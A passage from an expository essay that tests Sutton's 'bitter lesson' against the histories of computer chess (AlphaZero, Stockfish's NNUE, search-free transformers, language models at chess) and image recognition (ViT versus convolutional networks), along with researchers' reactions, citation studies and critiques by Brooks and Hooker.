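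## What later replaced the methods of Deep Blue and AlexNet

Deep Blue's evaluation function was handcrafted. AlexNet learned its features but kept convolution, which builds in an assumption about images. If built-in knowledge loses its value as computation grows, later developers should have been able to drop both handcrafted evaluation and convolution. Chess programmers eventually dropped handcrafted evaluation. Image researchers found that they could do without convolution but gained little by dropping it.

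### AlphaZero's games against itself

Twenty years after Deep Blue's win, the strongest chess programs still combined alpha-beta search with evaluation terms that people had written and tuned. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that had no such terms. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself.

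The researchers listed the domain knowledge they gave it:

- the rules of chess, which let the program work out the position after each move and score finished games
- a convolutional network with inputs and outputs laid out like the board
- the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness the training games contained
- a maximum game length, after which a game counted as a draw

AlphaZero had no piece values, opening book or endgame database.

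Its network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and a value for the position, from −1 for an expected loss to +1 for an expected win. The program refined these estimates with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many lines of play from the current position. Each simulation favoured moves that the network rated as probable, that had led to good values, and that few earlier simulations had tried. The program valued a move by averaging the values of the positions it reached through that move, whereas alpha-beta search assumes the best reply at every step.

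Training repeated three steps:

1. AlphaZero played a game against itself, running 800 simulations for each move.
2. The program scored the final position as a win, draw or loss.
3. The training procedure adjusted the network so that its values came closer to the results of the games, and its move probabilities came closer to the share of simulations that the search had spent on each move.

Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 50% each, and the search then spends 600 simulations on the first and 200 on the second. Training pushes the probabilities toward 75% and 25%, so the next search starts from a better guess. The quantity that training reduces is

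(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's prediction of it. If the network predicted +0.2 for a position and the player to move lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The second term compares the search's shares π with the network's probabilities *p*. The third penalises large parameters θ, which limits overfitting.

The chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours on 5,000 TPUs, Google's neural-network chips. A single chip would have needed about five years. During a match, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, searched 70 million. Compared with Deep Blue, AlphaZero did far more computation in training and examined far fewer positions in play.

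AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with the same algorithm, the same network design and nearly the same settings. Deep Blue could not have coped with a small change to the way pawns move. DeepMind used convolution in AlphaZero although it did not suit chess especially well. A pawn may move two squares only from its starting rank, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

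Go also provided a small test of built-in knowledge. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, and an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, used this to make eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry and still won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, according to the fuller account that Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

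### The disputed match with Stockfish

In the first match, in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the result not particularly meaningful. Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, printed his objections in full:

- Each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for spending extra time at critical points.
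- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
- It ran on 64 threads, far more than its developers had properly tested.
- Its table for storing positions it had already searched was much too small for that many threads.

Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions. He also said it was highly misleading to claim that AlphaZero had learned chess in four hours, given the hardware involved. Four hours was the time it took to pass Stockfish in training.

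The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had used a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had run on something like his laptop. That description fits the training better than the match, in which AlphaZero played on one machine with four TPUs and Stockfish used 64 threads, many more than a laptop has.

DeepMind addressed most of these objections in its 2018 paper, as chess24 pointed out. In the new 1,000-game match, each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish used the same set-up as in a leading computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

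AlphaZero's 64% score against Stockfish in 2017 corresponds to an Elo lead of 100 points, and its 57.45% score in 2018 to a lead of 52. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had expected. AlphaZero still won the 2018 match, and it also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it searched about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish searched.

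The match between AlphaZero and Stockfish showed that a program could reach the top level of chess without handcrafted evaluation, which researchers had tried to achieve since the 1990s. It didn't show which method made better use of equal computation, because the hardware was not comparable. Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and could not use TPUs, and AlphaZero's network would have been slow without them.

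### A small network inside a fast engine

Earlier programs with learned evaluations had mostly been too slow to compete. NeuroChess, which used a neural network with 175 handcrafted inputs, won only 13% of its games against the program GnuChess.

Silver and colleagues also suspected that alpha-beta was a poor match for neural networks. Suppose a program can reach three positions, each worth 0, and the network scores them +2, −1 and −1. A program that picks the highest score will overestimate its position by 2, although the average score is correct. Minimax passes the largest errors up the tree, while Monte Carlo search averages the scores, so errors tend to cancel out.

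Programmers of shogi engines designed a neural network fast enough for alpha-beta search. They called it NNUE, for efficiently updatable neural network, and Stockfish's developers added it in August 2020. The design relies on a typical move changing little on the board. In a simplified version, the first layer adds up 256 numbers for each of 32 pieces, which takes 8,192 additions. When a knight moves, the program can update the existing totals by subtracting the 256 numbers for the knight's old square and adding those for its new one, which takes only 512 operations.

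The developers trained the network on millions of positions that the engine had scored by searching to a moderate depth. Suppose a knight is about to attack a king and a rook at once. A handcrafted evaluation might score the position as equal, but a search a few plies deep would find that the knight wins the rook. By training on the search's scores, the network could learn to recognise the pattern without searching.

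Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* gives the first measured gains over the handcrafted evaluation:

| Test | Games | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|
| One thread, 10 seconds a game plus 0.1 seconds a move | 60,000 | 93 (±2) |
| Eight threads, 20 seconds a game plus 0.2 seconds a move | 40,000 | 89 (±2) |

Copeland reported in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish searched only about half as many positions a second with the network. The learned evaluation made the engine about 90 Elo points stronger from the start, even with the slower search. PC programmers had faced the same trade-off between speed and knowledge with handcrafted evaluation terms, and the simple evaluation in Fruit had often been the better choice.

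Stockfish kept both evaluations at first because the handcrafted one was faster and good enough in lopsided positions. On the day the network was added, a developer changed the engine to use the network only when the two sides had roughly equal material, according to Next Chess Move's test log *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946*. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, by Doggers, covers the first full release with the network. That release's gain over Stockfish 11 also includes other improvements.

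Stockfish's developers removed the handcrafted evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the neural network, according to the Stockfish wiki, as quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess. The release notes for Stockfish 16.1 announced the removal. That version also added a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge, much as Deep Blue's chips had used a fast evaluation before a slow one.

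The gap widened from 90 points to 250, which roughly fits parts (b) and (d) of Sutton's claim, that gains from built-in knowledge level off and that learned methods overtake it. But the two figures may come from different test conditions, and developers had little reason to keep improving an evaluation they were about to remove.

### Human knowledge in the training data and the inputs

The first Stockfish networks took in some handcrafted human chess knowledge through their training data. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that Stockfish's network learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess rules.

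Later versions of Stockfish also learned from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method, after the two engines' developers began to work together. According to Stockfish's notes for version 14, the collaboration accounted for part of that version's improvement, and the version was at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016. By version 18, Stockfish's training data included more than 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, the developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions.

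The scores in the training data now come from a network that learned mostly through self-play, but people still choose some of the inputs. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs that encode which pieces are under threat. Stockfish 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September, added inputs for pairs of pawns and removed some redundant threat inputs, according to its notes. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor and Stockfish 19 up to 44, but both versions also included other changes.

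Deep Blue's chips also had circuits for pieces in danger and for pawn structure. But its designers set the value of most of these patterns by hand, while Stockfish's network learns the values from examples. A programmer can therefore add a chess concept to Stockfish without knowing its value. This is hard to reconcile with part (c), that built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that scale, because the new inputs strengthened an engine that already used an enormous amount of training data.

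### Chess without search

AlphaZero and Stockfish both combine a learned evaluation with search. Ruoss and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested how well a network could play without search. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken one processor about 24 years.

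They then trained transformers to predict the scores. Given a position and a move, the network predicted which of 128 intervals between 0% and 100% contained the chance of winning. To play, the program ran the network once for each legal move and chose the move with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was 2299. The researchers offered three possible reasons:

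- People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and sometimes escape.
- The two groups of players rarely meet, so their ratings may not be comparable.
- Programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The network had no record of earlier moves, so in a winning position it sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. When it estimated that each of its top five moves had at least a 99% chance of winning, the program used Stockfish to choose among them. The 2895 rating includes this help from Stockfish.

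The network cannot have memorised its answers, because virtually every game reaches positions that no one has played before. The largest network solved 95.4% of the chess puzzles used to test it, and fewer than 2% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

Larger networks and more training data both helped. In a tournament among programs, networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters were rated 2025, 2259 and 2299. Networks with 7 million parameters or more overfitted when trained on 10,000 games but not on 100,000. These results support part (a), that general methods keep improving with scale, although the last doubling in size added only 40 points.

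The same tournament shows how much search still adds:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's value network | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela's value network | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest transformer | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | – | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds for each position | – | 2935 |

A search of only 400 simulations per move added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela. The largest transformer was still about 410 points weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether more scale would close that gap or whether it would take a new method.

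Without search, Leela's network beat the one from Ruoss and colleagues, despite less direct training. One likely reason is that its developers adapt it to chess. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) aimed for the strongest play possible, whereas Ruoss's team wanted to know whether a general network could imitate a search algorithm. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledged that Leela's transformers of similar size outperformed theirs with less computation, thanks to "clever domain-specific adaptations".

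### Language models at the chessboard

General language models are a harder test of generality, because they learn mostly from text and are not designed for chess. Even in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play at a rating of about 1755 against programs on Lichess, using only the written list of moves.

Chess ratings for newer models vary greatly with the test. Chessdom reported an estimated human rating of 1686 for OpenAI's o3, the winner of a 2025 exhibition on Google's Game Arena, and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok 4. *LLM CHESS* (2025) put o3 at about 758 on its low reasoning-effort setting, in games against an adjustable chess engine. The tests used different opponents, rating scales and tasks, so the 900-point difference between o3's ratings is not evidence of a change in strength.

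Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena, said that specialised engines would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". A later update, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, ranked Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash highest at chess and reported a large improvement over the previous generation.

A specialised language model has since come much closer to the engines. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, introduced Queen, which writes out a move and the reasons for it. Queen reached a rating of 2697 after 32 games, on a scale anchored to Lichess. It was more than 600 points ahead of OpenAI's Sol and more than 450 ahead of Gemini, both run at a high reasoning-effort setting.

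However, Queen receives the board position through a network from Leela. The Princeton researchers also trained it in seven rounds to imitate the results of search, which raised its rating by 915 points. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Leela's network rates 2987 alone, and the language model rates 514 without it. Queen puts an engine's judgment into words, with some loss of strength.

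The general models in the comparison have far more parameters than a chess network and used far more computation in training, but they play chess much worse. Their training covers many skills. In chess, Sutton's claim that general methods win therefore holds for a general learning method trained on chess, but not yet for a general system.

### Images as a row of patches

Image recognition went through a similar change eight years after AlexNet, when researchers tried to remove convolution. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), a nearly standard transformer applied to images.

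ViT cuts an image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, each with 768 colour values. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and processes the 196 lists much as a language model processes the words in a sentence.

Its layers then use an operation called attention. For each patch, the network calculates how relevant every patch is to it, including itself, and averages their lists of numbers, weighted by relevance. If the weights for a patch showing a dog's ear are 0.7 for itself, 0.2 for the dog's nose and 0.1 for its tail, the patch's new list of numbers is 70% ear, 20% nose and 10% tail. Training sets the parameters that determine these weights, so the network learns which parts of an image to combine.

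A convolutional layer can combine only nearby pixels, so AlexNet combines information from opposite ends of a photograph only in its later layers. ViT can combine distant patches in its first layer, but it has to learn from examples that neighbouring patches are usually related, an assumption built into AlexNet's design.

ViT drops only part of the knowledge that convolution builds in. It still divides every image into a grid and processes each patch with the same weights, much as convolution reuses its filters.

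As a result, ViT needs more data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's 1.3 million images alone, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they pre-trained it on collections of 14 million to 300 million images, it caught up and then moved ahead, and it took substantially less computation to train than the best convolutional networks. This is a clear example of the pattern Sutton described.

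### Convolutional networks with the same resources

The crossover was weaker evidence against convolution than it first appeared, because the two kinds of network differed in much more than attention. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) tested this by starting with an ordinary convolutional network and changing its design and training step by step to resemble those of a modern transformer, without adding attention. The resulting network, ConvNeXt, competed well with transformers in accuracy and scaling.

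The transformers in that comparison were hierarchical, a later kind that builds up from small areas of the image to larger ones. Their designers had put back some of the assumptions that ViT removed, so these models have built-in assumptions similar to those of convolutional networks.

*CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution and attention in one network. After training on 300 million images, one version nearly matched the best convolutional network in the comparison, using half the training time and parameters.

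*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) then challenged the belief that convolutional networks fall behind when data is abundant. Smith, Brock and colleagues trained a family of purely convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, more than 3,000 times as many as AlexNet had. Training compute ranged from 400 to 110,000 TPU core-hours.

The networks' error followed a power law over that range. After further training on ImageNet, they matched the published results of vision transformers trained with similar amounts of compute.

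The best versions of all three designs ended up very close together on ImageNet:

| Network | Design | Images in first stage of training | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 90.45% |
| CoAtNet-7 | Convolution and attention | 3 billion | 90.88% |
| Largest network of Smith and colleagues | Convolution | 4 billion | 90.4% |

The three results are within half a percentage point. This may be partly because ImageNet has a single official label per photograph, which leaves little room for improvement at this level. Smith and colleagues also compared their networks with published transformer results instead of training both kinds side by side, so small differences in training could have favoured either kind.

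Even so, the result counts against part (c) as it applies to convolution. If assuming that nearby pixels belong together held a network back at large scale, convolutional networks should have fallen further behind ViT as data and computation grew. Smith and colleagues found no such gap at a scale far beyond the one at which ViT first moved ahead. With enough data, convolution seems to have become unnecessary but not harmful.

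### What stayed in the chess engines

In both fields, learned features replaced handwritten ones. The image networks above do not use SIFT, and Stockfish no longer contains any handcrafted evaluation. Chess engines, however, kept more of their older methods than image networks did.

The chess engines that came after Deep Blue kept search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta, and 3444 for Leela, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. These ratings depend on the hardware each engine gets, but no engine without search is near either of them. Image classifiers have no real equivalent of search, because photographs have no rules like those a chess program uses to work out exactly what follows from a move.

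Chess engines also continued to rely on code engineered for speed. Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful computers, at least twice Deep Blue's rate, and its developers adapt the code to the instructions of particular processors. Within three years, NNUE restored the advantage that alpha-beta search had seemed to lose to AlphaZero, by making a learned evaluation quick enough to compute during a fast search.

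NNUE takes little compute only because a chess move changes just a few squares, so its design depends on a fact about the game, as convolution depends on a fact about images. Both facts describe the structure of the problem, and programmers can build them in without knowing what makes a position good or what a dog looks like. Deep Blue's rule for rooks and SIFT's limit of 0.2 were much more specific, and learned features made them unnecessary.

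## How researchers reacted, and what publication records show

In his case against built-in knowledge, Sutton wrote that most computer-chess researchers had relied on human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won. By his account, they "were not good losers" and said that brute force might have won this time, but that it was not a general strategy and not how people play chess. He named nobody and wrote 22 years after the match, so what researchers published at the time is a better guide to how they reacted.

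### Who had lost

By 1997 most chess programmers had long since turned to search. Marsland and Björnsson surveyed the field just before the May match in *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (1997) and reported that most of the effort had gone into search techniques, with less attention to chess knowledge. The historian Nathan Ensmenger dates the change to the early 1970s. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), he writes that programmers almost completely abandoned selective programs after Chess 4.0, which searched with alpha-beta, won the first American computer championships.

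Sutton's "majority" therefore does not describe chess programmers in 1997. Most of them used Deep Blue's basic method at lower speeds. Pioneer and PARADISE, the programs designed to reason like human players, were rare exceptions.

The description fits the wider field of AI better. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* page, AI researchers lost interest in chess from the 1970s, as brute-force programs began to dominate and science gave way to competition and business. Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy, who had both written tournament programs, shared the regret. In 1989 they described the dominance of minimax as AI's "fall from grace". Ensmenger quotes them as saying it was unfortunate that computer chess had been given such a powerful idea so early.

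Marsland and Björnsson also predicted that effort would shift from search to knowledge, because each extra ply helped less than the one before. They thought further major improvements had to come from knowledge. Stockfish's switch to a learned evaluation function in 2020 proved them partly right. The gain came from better evaluation, but through training rather than programmers' work. They had foreseen some of this too, since they expected tools that extract chess knowledge automatically from large databases to become more useful.

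### McCarthy's fruit flies

The best-known complaint came from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. Less than four weeks after the match, McCarthy wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in *Science*, that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

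He thought that the focus on tournaments had made programmers neglect three things that people do when they play:

- They consider only the promising moves.
- They notice that a move resembles one that failed in a similar position, and they reject it unless something important has changed. An early Soviet program had done this.
- They divide a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analyse each part before considering how they interact.

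McCarthy illustrated the last point with an imaginary board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. He expected people to play almost as well on it as on a normal board, while programs would face too many moves to search deeply.

McCarthy had a stake in the dispute. In the 1960s a selective program he had developed with Alan Kotok lost a match to a Moscow program, from Kronrod's institute, that searched every move. But he had made the same complaint eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, so he cannot have invented it to excuse that defeat. In an earlier draft, McCarthy (1989) wrote that chess programming had rarely pursued scientific aims and had become more like a sport and a business. The same year, in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (McCarthy, 1989), he proposed new kinds of competition.

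McCarthy said in 1997 that champion-level play was possible with enormously less computation than Deep Blue used. Hippke's experiments support this claim, suggesting that a modern engine could reach Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC. McCarthy also believed that chess programs had given up pruning around 1969, but by 1997 most of them were again cutting some lines short. Marsland and Björnsson describe the most common method, in which the program lets one side pass and abandons the line if that side's position is still too good for the opponent to allow. McCarthy later added a footnote after someone told him that even Deep Blue did some pruning.

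His claim about Go turned out worst. He wrote that dividing the position into parts was "absolutely necessary for Go" and that nobody knew how to make computers do it well. AlphaZero reached the top level of Go without anyone programming it to divide positions. Its network may have learned to do something similar, but Sutton recommended building systems that find such structure for themselves.

### Other reactions to the match

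Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, had told his students in 1996 that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, published in the *New York Times* three days after the match ended, McDermott (1997) admitted that he had been wrong. He thought Deep Blue was too narrow to count as intelligent in any broad sense, but he rejected the argument that it showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. A grandmaster might unconsciously compare a position with 10,000 others, and a computer that did the same would look just as blind as Deep Blue.

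Schaeffer, who in 1989 had regretted the dominance of minimax, wrote in 2001 that the AI community had been relieved when Deep Blue won, because researchers could move on to new problems. He also wrote that one could count the success of brute-force search among the main results of research on games.

IBM itself said publicly that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, because it did not simulate human thinking. Richard Korf, a computer scientist at UCLA, objected to this just before the match, arguing that AI should include any technique that lets a machine do intelligent tasks (Hoekenga 2007, *Mind over Machine*).

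Some often-quoted reactions have also been misdated. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought. Ensmenger presents this remark as a response to the 1997 victory, but the newspaper article Ensmenger cites appeared in 1996, the year Kasparov won the first match.

Hoekenga interviewed several critics ten years after the match, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus still thought that brute force in a game with formal rules revealed nothing interesting about intelligence. He said that calling Deep Blue a step toward human intelligence was like calling an ape's climb up a tree progress toward the moon. Dreyfus had criticised AI since the 1960s and had no rival program, so he was not one of the losing researchers Sutton described either.

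David Stork, who worked on pattern recognition, told Hoekenga that brute force works on some problems but not on the ones people consider crucial to intelligence, "like vision". Stork was right that exhaustive search would not solve vision and that progress would come from pattern recognition. But before the 1997 match he had suggested that chess would be the last famous AI problem that fast hardware would solve. AlexNet, which needed two graphics cards for training, is evidence against that.

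The objections Sutton attributed to the losers were therefore real and common, but many came from outside computer chess. McCarthy had made his before there was any defeat, so they could not have come from resentment at losing.

### Why chess and search suited each other

Ensmenger explains the success of search differently, using the history of genetics. Geneticists chose the fruit fly partly because it fitted easily into a laboratory, and as a result studies of heredity flourished while embryology received less attention. He argues that the choice of chess had a similar effect on AI.

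Chess offered AI researchers advantages that had little to do with intelligence. Players already had a written notation, a large literature, regular tournaments and numerical ratings, so programmers could test changes against published games and measure improvement by rating. Natural language researchers had no equivalent, and Ensmenger thinks this mattered greatly when AI's funders became sceptical in the 1970s.

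Minimax was also easy to write, tolerated errors, and played better on faster computers. One program from 1976, Microchess, fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. In 1958 Herbert Simon and his colleagues had valued chess programs as a way to simulate human thought, but programmers soon abandoned that aim because tournaments rewarded only wins.

Ensmenger concluded that computer chess distracted researchers from more general methods and produced little theory, which seems too harsh. Marsland and Björnsson note that chess programmers' method of searching one ply deep, then two, then three, later spread to theorem proving and other problems. When Ensmenger was writing, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs, and he reported hopes that Go would prove a better subject because brute force could not master it. Go did lead to a more general method, AlphaZero, but its training relied on enormous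 computation, which is hardly the return to human-like reasoning that many critics wanted.

### Neural networks before and after AlexNet

McDermott also wrote in his 1997 article, 15 years before AlexNet, that the press and some philosophers had hailed neural networks as a revolution, but AI researchers had simply added them to their toolkit as a technique that worked some of the time. He listed them alongside game-tree search.

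Computer-vision researchers could be more hostile. In their 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators. The stated reason was that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The account may be one-sided, since LeCun had worked with Hinton and they told the story after their own approach had won. Still, the reported objection closely resembles McCarthy's complaint about chess, because in both cases critics wanted a system to explain something as well as perform well.

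Vision researchers changed their methods quickly after AlexNet won. Most ImageNet entrants switched to convolutional networks within a year, and even teams that had entered Fisher vectors in 2012, such as VGG, soon followed. The chess researchers Sutton described as poor losers did not react this way. One likely reason is that a rival group could copy AlexNet cheaply with a published paper and two graphics cards, whereas nobody could easily build another Deep Blue.

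### Scoring twenty years of abstracts

Publication records show less of what researchers felt, but they cover far more people. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) studied papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. Yousefi and Collins randomly sampled 200 papers from each year and had the language models GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the titles and abstracts.

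Each model scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five questions:

1. Does it rely on learning rather than human engineering?
2. Does it rely on search rather than hand-written rules of thumb?
3. Does it improve with more computation?
4. Is it general rather than specific to one problem?
5. Does it follow fundamental principles rather than imitate human or biological intelligence?

The scores for learning and for improvement with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise in the same way. This sharper rise began about three years after AlexNet, so the literature as a whole changed more slowly than the contest entrants did.

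Yousefi and Collins then tested whether papers with higher total scores received more citations than others from the same year. The share of the variation in citations that the scores could account for went up and down:

| Conference year | Variation in citations explained by the total score |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.0% |
| 2012 | 2.4% |
| 2014 | 3.0% |
| 2015 | 17.0% |
| 2016 | 12.8% |
| 2017 | 13.3% |
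| 2019 | 2.1% |
| 2021 | 0.2% |
| 2024 | 9.2% |

In 2015, each extra point for agreement with the bitter lesson, out of a possible 50, was associated with about 15% more citations, so a five-point difference was associated with about twice as many. Yousefi and Collins concluded that agreement with the bitter lesson had become more important over time, but their figures fit a short-lived effect better. Papers that used deep learning probably stood out from 2015 to 2017. Once most papers used it, the score no longer separated highly cited papers from the rest.

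The scores are also open to doubt. The instructions for the first question listed neural networks and deep learning as examples of learning, and handcrafted features as examples of engineering, so an abstract may have scored high mainly because it mentioned neural networks. The instructions also summarised Sutton's conclusion, and the models' training data included text written after deep learning became dominant. No human experts checked the scores. The three models' scores agreed fairly well on the first four questions but hardly at all on the fifth.

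The sample also includes only papers the conference accepted, so it cannot show whether reviewers rejected good work on neural networks before 2012. That is the part of Sutton's story that most needs testing.

### What shared benchmarks reward

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review, summarises Bernard Koch and David Peterson's research on the methods that researchers stopped using. Several families of methods, including support vector machines, boosting and Bayesian networks, declined rapidly after the deep learning boom around 2014. Koch and Peterson blame this partly on benchmarks that reward one or a few measures, such as accuracy. Developers can reliably make a neural network more accurate by making it larger, but many other methods have no equally reliable way to improve. Koch and Peterson argue that if researchers can publish in the best venues only by setting accuracy records,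 the safest choice is to make small improvements to a method that already works.

The timing alone cannot confirm this, because the older methods would also have faded if they were worse. In image recognition, Chatfield and colleagues' comparison of networks with Fisher vectors is good evidence that the older methods were worse, and the ImageNet contest still accepted entries that used handcrafted features.

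But a benchmark can be fair to every entrant and still favour one kind of method. The ImageNet contest set no limit on computation, which gave an advantage to teams whose networks could use a week of GPU time. It also gave no credit for needing few examples or for explaining how recognition works, which LeCun's reviewers had reportedly asked for.

AlexNet's success is no longer disputed, but the argument has continued. A vision laboratory at Brown University (2026) wrote in February that the bitter lesson had been true in computer vision "for some time now". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), published in August, makes a broader complaint than Koch and Peterson's. It describes a closed cycle in which the people who decide how to evaluate AI systems also build them and benefit from their use. This is an argument about power rather than a measurement, and it does not show that a different benchmark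 would have produced a different winner in 2012.

McCarthy had proposed testing that kind of question in chess with a tournament in which every program ran on the same model of computer and had one second per move. An equivalent ImageNet contest, with a fixed limit on training computation, would have shown how much of AlexNet's lead depended on using more computation than its rivals.

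## Whether the two cases support a general rule

Two fields are too few to establish a rule for all of AI. Sutton also explained why he expected the same result elsewhere, and his explanation has four steps:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
2. General methods can use the extra computation.
3. Effort spent on built-in knowledge takes effort away from those methods and makes systems harder to scale.
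4. Built-in knowledge therefore loses in the long run.

### Will computation keep getting cheaper?

The fall in price has a long record behind it. Hippke's 200-fold speedup of the old chess engine Rebel is one example.

It is less certain that the fall in the cost of computation will continue. A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, in which he wrote that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip moving from one year to twenty. At the slower rate, computation grows only 1.4-fold in a decade. Brooks also pointed out that smaller transistors used proportionally less power only until around 2006. He put the power needed by a self-driving car's computers at about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

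AI developers got around the limits of single chips by buying more of them, so training computation grew far faster than Moore's law between 2012 and 2018. This answers Brooks's objection for those years, but it also weakens Sutton's explanation. Falling prices give every researcher more computation for the same money, while growing budgets help only those who can pay. No budget can grow that fast for long, and Brooks complained that the cost was already beyond individuals and even large university departments.

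Cheaper computation does not make data cheaper. Deep Blue needed only faster chips to search more positions, and AlphaZero used computation to produce its own training games, but AlexNet needed photographs that people had taken and labeled. Falling computation prices therefore support Sutton's prediction best in fields where a program can generate its own examples, such as games with exact rules.

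### Methods that suit the available chips

Experiments in both fields found that search and learning can make use of more computation, but hardware suits some methods better than others. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks are one of her main examples. The basic methods existed for decades before researchers began to run them on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for other purposes.

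AlexNet fits her description well, because graphics cards are good at doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. A method that needed a different kind of calculation would have gained much less from them.

Sutton could accept all this, since he claims that methods that can use cheap computation win, whatever the reason they can use it. But which methods can use it depends partly on which chips companies choose to build, so a very general method can still lose because nobody makes a chip for it.

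Chess is a partial test of whether a method wins because suitable chips happen to exist. The designers of Belle and Deep Blue built circuits to fit alpha-beta search, so their method did not depend on that luck. Learned evaluation later beat handcrafted evaluation both on neural-network chips, in AlphaZero, and on ordinary processors, in Stockfish, so the choice of chip is unlikely to explain why handcrafted evaluation lost.

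The question is harder to settle in image recognition than in chess, and it may become harder still. Brooks warned that special-purpose chips tie the hardware to a particular network structure. If chipmakers design for the leading method, its rivals start at a disadvantage unrelated to their merits.

### Does built-in knowledge take effort away from scaling?

Sutton told Patel that starting with human knowledge and then adding scalable methods need not be a bad approach, but that in practice it had always turned out badly. He suggested that researchers become attached to their first approach, but admitted that this was speculation. Stockfish is a counterexample to "always", since it recently improved by using inputs for threatened pieces.

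Brooks mainly objected that learning systems also take a great deal of human effort, but in different places. People design the network, choose how to train it, label the data and work out which shortcuts a special chip can take. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work, and wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy.

However, some of this effort produces more widely useful results than the rest. Deep Blue's rule about rooks behind pawns is useful only in chess, while residual connections help many kinds of networks. A field that replaces the first kind of work with the second does not save effort at the time, but it can reuse the results.

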